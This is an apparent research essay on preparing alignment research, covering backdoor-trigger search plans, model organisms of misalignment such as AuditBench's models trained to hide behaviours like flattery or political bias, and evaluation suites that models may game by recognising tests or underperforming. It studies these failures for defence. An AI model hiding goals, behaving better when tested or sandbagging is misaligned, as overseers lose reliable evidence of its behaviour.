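Hastings-Woodhouse does not say what a protocol should contain, and its contents may matter more when AI systems follow it than when people do. Resolution points out that current models can help to prove clearly stated theorems and run well-specified experiments, but do not yet match the best human researchers in judging which ones are worth the effort. An experienced person can fix a vague plan while following it, but a thousand copies of a model might all follow it in the wrong direction, so whoever writes the plan has to supply more of the judgement.

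In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that someone write an "anytime alignment" plan. The plan would list the specific actions developers should take if transformative AI suddenly turned out to be only months away with existing techniques.

He gave only an outline. The developers would try to train an AI system for a particular helpful task, such as a kind of safety research. Before the full training, they would run small contained experiments based on current alignment agendas until they saw a specified behaviour. They would then train the system more broadly while limiting what it could do. Whoever wrote the plan would estimate the chance of catastrophe if developers followed it, publish the estimate and ask critics to explain why they disagreed.

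This outline is still a template, because it leaves the task, the experiments and the required behaviour blank. Filling in these blanks would be worthwhile even for people who think late concentration will fail, because a completed plan would give developers something to do if the response window were too short for any research programme. The plan would need updating whenever the best available methods changed.

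### One subproblem, rewritten

One question on UK AISI's page on complexity theory is whether AI systems contain enough information for researchers to construct the contexts in which the systems might behave maliciously. A team new to the subject could not start on this question, because it does not specify a model, a kind of malice, or what counts as enough information.

A planner can narrow it by starting with deliberately planted flaws. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that generate natural-sounding text to bring out a particular behaviour. One of its tasks uses ten models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a certain trigger. The researcher knows the bad behaviour and has to find the trigger. The plan below builds on that task, but its quantities are invented.

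| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A search that uses a model's internals finds triggers better than a search that uses only its outputs. This bears on whether developers could detect exploration hacking, and so on the first claim of the debate sketch. |
| Dependencies | None at the start. A later study of models that hold back in debates would use whichever search wins. |
| Materials | The ten backdoored models, two for practice and eight for the test. One rented graphics processor for 72 hours, 40 for practice and 32 for the test. |
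| First experiments | Week 1: confirm that the known triggers work on the practice models, then run the output-only search on them. Week 2: tune the internal search on the same two models. Week 3: run each search for two hours on each test model. |
| Success | The internal search scores higher on at least seven of the eight test models. The score is how strongly the text it finds pushes the model towards the bad behaviour, and the text must read as ordinary English. |
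| Stop | The internal search scores higher on four or fewer. |
| Skills | Programming and some experience of running language models. An interpretability researcher should be available for two hours a week. |

The thresholds come from a short calculation. If the two searches were equally good, each would win on a given model half the time, and the internal search would win on seven or more of the eight with probability (8 + 1)/2⁸, or about 3.5%. If its true win rate is 90%, it will pass about 81% of the time, and the team will wrongly abandon it only about once in 200 attempts. With five or six wins, the team should get more test models and repeat the comparison. The test is not sensitive to small advantages, so a search with a true win rate of 70% would pass only about a quarter of the time.

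Someone should also download the models and run the code before handing over the plan. This might take a day, but without it the newcomer could easily spend their first week tracking down missing files.

Success on the narrower question would justify the next study, on models that hold back deliberately, but it would not show that developers can rule out exploration hacking. Planted triggers may be easier to find than a strategy that a model has developed for itself, and some backdoors may be impossible to detect before the trigger appears. The planner should keep the original question with the plan so that later teams can see how much the narrower one leaves out.

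### Whether early plans fix the wrong questions

A plan can be clear and well equipped but address the wrong question. When a field's basic concepts are unsettled, a detailed plan may even do harm, because people who have built datasets and trained recruits around a question will be reluctant to drop it. Resolution, whose founders include people who worked on UK AISI's list, suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. The list includes the question of whether its central notion of stability is the right one.

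Recent work on debate gives this worry some support. Theorists have mostly asked which answers a human judge could check with the help of AI debaters, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the field should centre on learning instead. If so, a large team that spent 2025 refining the existing protocols may have been working on the less important part of the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and stick to their task yet still reveal information in the transcript that they should not, a problem that a safety case covering only honesty would miss.

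But critics can find such gaps more easily when someone has written the argument down. The debate sketch spelled out how success in debate was supposed to lead to honesty, and honesty to safety, so others could say which step was too weak. The UK AISI team also learned from writing it. One member wrote that exploration hacking now looked like a larger share of the problem than before, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

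Work on stability shows how a precise question can lead to a better one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a debater, Alice, who defends a claim by saying that two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it, though a majority would be enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Her opponent, Bob, therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching her if he checks a random paper from those she counts.

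If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported the claim, one bad paper would change the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate gave for the same class of problems.

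Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without any information about how they reach them. All the earlier theory had made that assumption. The result ends any plan to keep improving protocols in this way, and it identifies the assumption to change next. Tom Reed, summarising a 2026 interview with Irving, similarly writes that negative results could justify slowing down or moving resources elsewhere.

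Another reason to write plans early is that planning takes fewer resources than the research itself. Four people wrote the debate sketch, while the average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000. A mistaken plan is also easy to discard before people and money are committed to it. Karnofsky recommends a habit that suits this stage: writing a naive proposal for an informative experiment, explaining in detail what is wrong with it, then writing a better one and criticising that.

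On balance, the objection is a good reason to keep plans short. A planner might describe the first six months in detail and the rest in a page, list the concepts the plan assumes, and pay a researcher from a rival agenda to critique the plan. Subproblems that would still matter if the method changed deserve the most detail.

Early planning is much less useful when the research aims to find a missing concept, as in much of agent foundations, because nobody can specify the first experiments for an idea that no one has had yet. A funder that thinks the evidence might come to favour such an agenda would do better to pay a few people to start thinking now, since this is the kind of work a large team is least able to speed up later.

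## Building and checking model organisms in advance

A team could start the three-week comparison of search methods immediately, because other researchers have already built ten models with known triggers. Without those models, the team would first have to train and test its own.

Researchers can measure how well a method works by testing it on models with known flaws. When a method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method missed something. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as its reason for using four kinds of model organism to test whether one family of training methods suppresses bad behaviour or makes it worse. The same models could help funders choose between agendas, since researchers can test each agenda's methods on the same planted flaw long before it appears naturally.

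### The 2023 proposal

The term "model organism" comes from biology. The US National Institutes of Health formally recognised it in 2000, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that it is older. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues proposed model organisms as a new pillar of alignment research. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal once people are using it. Because a model that deceives well would evade detection, they wanted to start with models whose deception researchers had built in or could observe.

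In one design, a prompt gives the model an unwanted goal, and labels indicate whether it is in training or in use. The model can reason in a scratchpad that the training process never scores. Researchers train the model to be helpful and honest, then switch the label from training to use and check whether the unwanted goal comes back.

Hubinger and colleagues described model organisms that vary in realism. In the least realistic, a model misbehaves because researchers trained or told it to, which shows only that it is capable of misbehaving. In increasingly realistic cases, the behaviour emerges in a setup that makes it unusually likely, under normal training, or despite training meant to prevent it. The amount of help a model needs to misbehave is a rough measure of how far away the failure is from happening naturally.

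They wanted researchers to build model organisms as soon as possible, ideally before putting much effort into alignment techniques. Some techniques, such as scalable oversight, work better with more capable AI. For these, they suggested something close to what late concentration requires: building model organisms with the current generation of models, then returning to the techniques with the next generation, when better tests would be available.

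They also wrote that a new demonstration can take just a day, given the right idea. But later work has shown that a model can display the planted behaviour and still be a poor test, and finding this out takes much longer than a day. This checking time is the main reason to keep a stock of models built and checked in advance.

### AuditBench, a stock of 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a stock of this kind for testing alignment auditing, the search for hidden behaviour in AI systems. It consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every reply, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in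 policy discussions.

The team trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that behaved that way. The team then gave each model one of two kinds of further training, both of which made models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. This gave four training configurations for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

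An AI agent investigated each model by talking to it, then submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Human auditors could not repeat investigations this way, because someone who has learned the answer cannot start afresh on the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026 that the basic agent succeeded about 37% of the time and the best tools more than 50%. The full paper gives 35.5% and 58.0% respectively. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examine a network's internals did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3.8 points on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. Some tools produced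 good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a tool's value also depends on who uses it.

The training method strongly affected how easily the agent found a flaw. Average success across tools was 51.3% in the easiest configuration and 22.2% in the hardest. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained configurations. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A funder whose stock held only document-trained models would have overestimated the tool's success rate on conversation-trained models by a factor of nearly three.

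### Traces of narrow training

One explanation is that training on a single subject leaves a clue that a natural flaw might not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They ran each pair on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (short pieces of text). When they added this difference to an organism's activations as it wrote, the organism produced text much like its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes gave baking instructions in reply to an unrelated request.

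An AI agent that could see the traces left by narrow training identified the general purpose of that training for 91% of the model organisms. The best agent without access to the traces did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A tool could therefore score well on these organisms by detecting narrow training, but miss a flaw that developed during a model's normal training.

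Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. Every example concerned the same subject, so the model could do better on them by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, the models did worse on the training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text.

### Different recipes for the same behaviour

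A strongly planted behaviour should be easier to find than a weak one, which might explain some of the differences between recipes. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by making the behaviours about equally strong. They built 61 models from two small base models, using seven training recipes and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model for that quirk.

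Even so, some versions were much easier to detect than others. No recipe was always the easiest to detect, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the detection tool and sometimes the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Changing how the data was generated did affect detection, even when the quirk, recipe and strength stayed the same.

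Quirks were often harder to find when the team worked them into a model's normal later training. The team also made 96 "students", models that learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of a "teacher" model that had it. The quirk was usually harder to find in students than in models trained on it directly. An AI investigator using a tool that describes a network's activations in words identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The team suggests this is because students learn the quirk from ordinary-sounding replies, without being trained on the oddly written text used to train their teachers.

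The study used base models with only about a billion parameters and a harmless topic, submarines, so the size of these effects may be quite different for deception in a frontier model. But it is still a good reason not to judge a tool on organisms made by a single recipe.

### Damage to the rest of the model

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a good model organism. It should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep the general abilities of its base model, and have natural outputs and internal activity. The paper applies these criteria to 80 released models from Pando, a suite whose models follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's level, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 46.7%.

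To measure naturalness, Wang and colleagues had both models solve the same maths problems and asked an AI judge which one had written each solution. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1. A judge that guesses is right half the time, which gives a perfect score. A score of 46.7% means the judge was right about 77% of the time. This result applies to the released Pando models, not organisms in general. When they planted the same rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, naturalness improved significantly.

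Damage of this kind can change how good a tool looks. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* suite, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with the success of the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words. Damaged organisms may therefore make this tool look worse than it is, while the traces of narrow training make other tools look better. The direction of the correlation varied in Wang and colleagues' own models, which had planted biases in medical decisions. An interpretability tool revealed more about race-bias models with better medical accuracy, but less about gender-bias models with better chat quality. These are only correlations, and the recipe may affect both a model's abilities and the tool's success. But they suggest that no standard correction would make a score on a damaged organism fair.

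Other damage is visible in conversation. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions they took. Frontier models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while the least consistent organism averaged more than two. One organism, known for adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" A researcher would therefore be wrong to study this organism as an example of a model with a stable, hidden identity.

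Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that released organisms often followed instructions less well than their base models and had less coherent preferences. Some also leaked their training text. A smaller set of AuditBench models mentioned the fictional AI system or company from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 outputs, although the prompts had not introduced them. Independent researchers replied that a tool built to find such leaks detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than any tool the AuditBench team had tried. Such a tool could be useless against a deceptive model that had never been trained on a description of its own flaw.

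Another reader thought much of the evidence for damage was weak. A model trained to be poetic or to flatter people will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and this may not matter for some studies. But the reader agreed that obvious quirks are a problem for anyone who wants a hard test of auditing.

### Whether ordinary training data repairs the damage

An obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text or conversations into the training data. Four teams tried this and got different results.

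| Team | Effect of mixing in ordinary data |
|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Traces fell sharply, but one base model also learned the planted facts less well |
| Szablewski and colleagues | In eight comparisons with one tool, detection became harder in two, easier in two and stayed about the same in four |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons |
| Graham and colleagues | Two politically slanted models became as consistent as their base model |

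The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things. The medical models of Wang and colleagues had almost no traces to remove, and the added conversations introduced their own style. With one set of conversations, 11.1% of the models' reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, while Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is a specific reason for it. It seems best to try mixing as one more recipe and keep it only if the results of the checks improve.

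### A procedure for building a stock

The following steps would catch most of these problems:

1. Choose a behaviour that a candidate agenda needs to find or remove, and the conditions under which it should appear.
2. Plant it by several recipes.
3. Check how often it appears under those conditions and without them.
4. Compare each version's abilities and naturalness with those of the base model.
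5. Record the recipe and the results of the checks.
6. Repeat the work when a much better base model becomes available.

A safety case sketch is a good source of behaviours for the first step, because it shows which failures would undermine the safety argument. For example, a team studying exploration hacking in debate might train a model to leave out its strongest argument in debates about chemistry but argue normally about everything else.

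For the second, the team could use invented documents, demonstrations, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and imitation of another organism. Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over demonstrations because models trained on them kept more of their medical accuracy for all three biases. An easily damaged recipe may still be worth including as a contrast. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which configuration best resembles future frontier models, so a team should report results for each recipe as well as the average.

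The third step needs both measurements, because a model that left out its best argument in 80% of chemistry debates and 75% of history debates would just be a poor debater. The team should also confirm that the model can produce the missing argument when asked in another setting, since otherwise training may have erased the knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) made a similar check on models that were meant to perform badly only on hard security vulnerabilities. Many behaved as intended, but none could fully describe the hard vulnerabilities when tested, partly because even the base model could not find them reliably. Because a model cannot hide an ability it never had, some organisms will have to wait for better base models.

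Small tests can mislead in the fourth step. Wang and colleagues gave their judge 100 questions. If the judge is guessing, chance will typically move its accuracy about 5 percentage points from 50%, so a result of 58% is weak evidence of damage. With 400 questions, the typical error falls to 2.5 points, and the same result would be much stronger evidence.

Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both warn against training organisms to do well on these measures, since a model could score well on all of them and still be unrealistic. A team could guard against this by having someone else run one check that the builders have not seen.

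It should also reserve some organisms for final tests, because researchers who adjust a method on every model have none left to test it on fairly. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on only 12 of the 56 models.

### Merging a model with its base

When an organism shows the behaviour but has lost other abilities, the team can sometimes repair it without further training. Wang and colleagues average the organism's weights, the numbers that make up its network, with those of its base model:

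W = (1 − q) × base + q × trained.

Here q is between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the result is the trained organism, and at q = 0 it is the base model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the organism. With q = 0.8, the merged weight is

0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58.

The same calculation applies to every weight in the network. It keeps 80% of each change that training made.

This helps if the side effects fade faster than the planted behaviour. They did in one of the medical models, which had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. It showed the bias 72% to 76% of the time at both q = 1 and q = 0.8, and the rate fell below Wang and colleagues' threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower. As they lowered q, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and reasoning naturalness from 91% to 100%. A team can therefore lower q in small steps until the behaviour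 fails its check, then go back one step.

The best value of q will differ between organisms, but trying several takes little compute. Developers often store what a model has learned as a small add-on to the base model, and merging then only requires multiplying the add-on by q. The team could also use the method to make a series of organisms whose flaw ranges from obvious to faint, which would show how strong a flaw has to be before a tool can find it. They would have to check each organism, since the behaviour does not weaken in proportion to q.

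### Storing models or storing recipes

Researchers can use a finished model organism on the first day and compare a new method with every earlier method tried on it, but the organism is still built on an old base model. A recipe, which consists of the data, code, settings and checks that produced the organism, takes longer to use, but a team can apply it to newer base models.

As an invented example, suppose a new model organism takes ten weeks: four to design the behaviour and generate data, two to train, and four to check and repair. Having a finished model ready saves all ten weeks if its base model is still suitable, while having only the recipe saves the first four.

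| In storage | Average saving if the old base model has a 40% chance of being suitable | Average saving if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model only | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Recipe only | 3.6 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Both | 6 weeks | 4.2 weeks |

The table assumes that the recipe has a 90% chance of being usable, and that it is always usable when the finished model is. Recipes last longer than finished models, but both are worth keeping, especially as files are cheap to store. A team can also compare its rebuilt models with the old ones.

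Recipes can also go out of date as base models change. The AuditBench team released its models, training data and software, and rebuilt the suite on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model that can reason step by step before it answers. Arcadia Alignment found that one of the rebuilt organisms used this reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the base model. The recipe still planted the behaviour, but it damaged a feature that the suite's Llama models did not have. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, and that its main results came from the Llama versions.

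The *Lottery* results also show that the same recipe can produce an organism that is easier or harder to audit when it is applied to a different base model, so a team using a stored recipe would still need the four weeks of checking. The stored recipe should also include the training data, because AuditBench's demonstrations came from a special version of Claude and an outside team might not be able to generate them again.

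### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Even a carefully checked model organism has a flaw that researchers introduced, whereas a natural flaw might develop gradually over a long period of training and affect much more of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could make their models easier to audit than the systems people are worried about. Szablewski and colleagues also expect flaws that arise earlier in training to be harder to detect.

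One reply, in *on model organisms 1*, borrows a distinction from biology between species studied because they represent other species and "knockouts", animals in which researchers have disabled one gene to see what changes. AI model organisms with planted flaws are more like knockouts. They can show whether a tool detects a particular known change even if they don't represent other models. On this view, it is a mistake to use them to estimate how common natural flaws are or how often a tool would find one.

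Arcadia Alignment makes a related distinction between severe and realistic model organisms. Researchers who want to understand how a flaw arises need a realistic one, while those testing a remedy may prefer a severe one, because a remedy that works near the worst case should also work on milder cases. This argument is good for testing ways to remove a flaw but weaker for testing ways to find one, since a severe flaw may be easier to find.

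Researchers can also make model organisms more realistic, as Hubinger and colleagues intended, by planting behaviours during normal training or by changing the training conditions until the behaviour emerges without direct instruction. These methods make the organisms more like models that develop the behaviour naturally, but cannot show that no difference remains.

The objection therefore weakens the evidence from a tool's successes more than the evidence from its failures. If a tool cannot find a planted flaw of the kind it was designed for, in an organism that has passed the checks, its supporters need a specific reason to expect better results on natural flaws. If the tool does find the flaw, that only justifies testing it on harder cases.

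Natural flaws could provide that test. When a developer finds one, it could save that version of the model, along with a record of how the flaw was found, and let researchers run the same tools on it. There may be only a handful of such cases, but they would show whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on natural ones. Until someone makes that comparison, a high score on a stock of model organisms is a reason to keep testing an agenda, but not enough on its own to justify moving most of the field's effort to it.

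## Keeping evaluation suites, tools and access usable

A stored recipe for a model organism goes out of date when developers change how they build models, but an evaluation suite can go out of date simply because models get better. Once models pass nearly every item, the suite is saturated and its shelf life (the time it stays useful) is over, because it can no longer measure how much models differ.

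Late concentration requires two kinds of evaluation suite. Capability suites measure what models can do, which helps planners judge how long the response window will last and whether an alignment method makes a model less useful. Alignment suites measure how models tend to behave. Both must work when the trigger occurs, on models that have not been built yet.

### How quickly METR's task suite wore out

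The best-documented example is the capability suite of METR, the evaluator that estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

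A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and an agent with that horizon can still fail at tasks a person could do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method needs tasks that the model fails, because without them it can't measure the limit of the model's ability. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which had 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. The estimates of strong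 models' abilities became more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

When METR adopted a new task suite, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. The oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Others had been too far behind the frontier on release to affect the trend. These gaps matter because the new tasks changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The difference between a withdrawn model's old score and a newer model's score on the new suite therefore partly reflects the change of tasks. A research team can avoid this problem by running its baseline models on a new suite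 before their developers withdraw them, as METR managed to do for two models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

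A rough formula would have predicted this. Let H be the current horizon, C the longest horizon that the suite can measure reliably, and D the time in which horizons double. The remaining shelf life is

D × log₂(C/H).

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, a third of the 16-hour limit, which left 1.58 doublings. At the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024, those would take about 141 days. METR posted its warning 140 days after it added Opus 4.5 to the chart. The close agreement is partly luck, since the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 would have given nearly seven months. By the same formula, longer tasks add little to the shelf life, because doubling C adds only one doubling time, while each new task takes people twice as long to complete.

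METR also funded and helped develop a benchmark of much larger tasks, which Rein (2026) announced in April in *MirrorCode*. An AI model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks.

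Models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode before its builders finished it, but it still had some use at that point. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model still failed the most complex tasks.

### Measurement in late 2026

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

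Measuring long tasks is expensive. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 4,000 hours of skilled work, or $600,000 at $150 an hour, even if every attempt succeeded. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons also grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. To test a model at the limit of its ability two years from now, a suite would need tasks of roughly 4,000 hours each, or two years of full-time work. A funder who expects a late trigger should therefore pay to keep people and software that can produce new tasks, because any suite finished today will probably be too easy by then.

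The November update also includes work that a computer cannot check. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of these evaluations useful. But Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago every model was clearly below it.

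OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from a saturated suite. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but a model with a work-week horizon on well-specified tasks would be expected to do far better. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them. Funders who want to know how much alignment research AI agents could take over should test the agents on parts of it, such as choosing the next experiment, even if people have to grade the answers.

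A trigger should not depend on an exact time horizon either. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a trigger set at 100 hours could then come more than four months too early or too late, which is as long as all the planning takes in the unprepared programme.

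### Why alignment suites fail differently

A near-perfect score on a capability suite is a clear sign that the suite needs harder tasks, but on an alignment suite it could mean either that the model is well behaved or that the suite has stopped working.

The main reason is that models can recognise tests. METR writes that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of its real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the suite will record misbehaviour in 2% of all the tests. If the next model behaves the same way in use but recognises 90% of the tests, the recorded rate falls to 0.4%. A funder might mistake this for a fivefold improvement and concentrate funding on whichever agenda seemed to produce it.

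METR is considering several remedies. It could build highly realistic simulations, although it is unsure whether this is feasible. It could look for signs in a model's written reasoning or internal activity that the model is thinking about being tested. It might also study how companies could track and investigate misbehaviour in real use. Evidence from real use does not depend on fooling the model with a test, but it arrives only after something has gone wrong, and there may be too little of it to compare two agendas.

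A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make a capability suite seem less saturated than it is. METR has improved the automated monitors that look for this and for cheating, and has begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with evaluations.

Researchers can check that an alignment suite still works by running it on model organisms, such as those in AuditBench. At least one organism should misbehave only when it does not recognise a test, because an organism that misbehaves everywhere cannot reveal the problem METR describes. Researchers should also report how often new models recognise the tests alongside the rate of misbehaviour.

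### Designs that last longer

A fixed list of tasks becomes outdated all at once, whereas a task generator can supply new ones for each generation of models. Bloom, the template described earlier, does this for tests of behaviour. MirrorCode uses a simpler method. It asks for the same programs in different languages, which turns its 22 released programs into 132 tasks. The main drawback of generated tasks is that they need checking. MirrorCode uses open-source programs, so models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screens for memorisation but cannot rule out that memorisation helps the models. For a test of behaviour, someone has to read a sample of the scenarios and confirm that what the software counts as misbehaviour really is.

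AI can do some of this work. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the organisation's benchmark builders discuss how AI can speed up development. But METR's researchers could not use any of the evaluations that models designed for them, so people probably still have to decide what to test.

Builders can also make it possible to raise the difficulty later. MirrorCode sorts its programs by size, and Epoch AI leaves the small ones out of its current leaderboard. The remaining 15 programs, each in two languages, give 30 tasks. Epoch AI also allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, ten times the earlier limit for most tasks. These changes keep the results informative, but the new scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper. Hard tasks are also expensive. Epoch AI runs each task three times, so testing one model takes 90 runs. That would cost about $23,000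 if every run cost $251, like the bioinformatics toolkit, or $234,000 if every run cost $2,600, like one of the largest programs.

Some tasks have no fixed top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked six AI models to cut it further and compared their gains with what people achieve for the same money. People gain roughly 1% for every $2,500. The two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise, so such tests need repeated measurement. Each run could cost up to $10,000.

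An alignment suite could use the same idea by recording how much effort an auditor needs to make a model misbehave. If that rises from ten minutes to ten hours, the suite can still distinguish models that would all pass a short test. But its results would depend on the auditor's skill, so researchers would have to use the same auditor throughout or retest the old models when they switch to a better one.

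Held-out items help show whether a model has learned the test instead of the ability. Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private. METR also has private tasks, and when it tests open models it uses only computing providers that will not retain the data. But outsiders cannot check private items for mistakes, and a small private set provides little evidence. Suppose a model solves 60% of the public programs but only one of three private ones. Even if it had memorised nothing, it would score this low or lower 35% of the time. With 30 private programs, the chance of it solving 10 or fewer would be less than 1%.

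Private items, like reserved model organisms, also become less informative with use. A planner could divide the items into batches and open a new batch only for a major decision, such as whether the evidence justifies concentrating on one agenda.

All of these designs still need regular checks. METR runs each of its tasks six times for every model it evaluates, which makes about 1,000 runs. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day, because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to review runs that look like cheating. If six important models come out in a year, keeping one such suite up to date would take a team 6 to 12 weeks. That time is justified for a suite that several agendas would use. If a suite serves a single unlikely agenda, it seems better to store the generator and check once a year that it still runs.

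### Shared software for running evaluations

Evaluators need software to give tasks to a model, run its tools safely and record the results. METR wrote its own, called Vivaria, in 2023. For version 1.1 of its suite, it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI that many other evaluators use. Before switching, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria, minutes | Horizon in Inspect, minutes |
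|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
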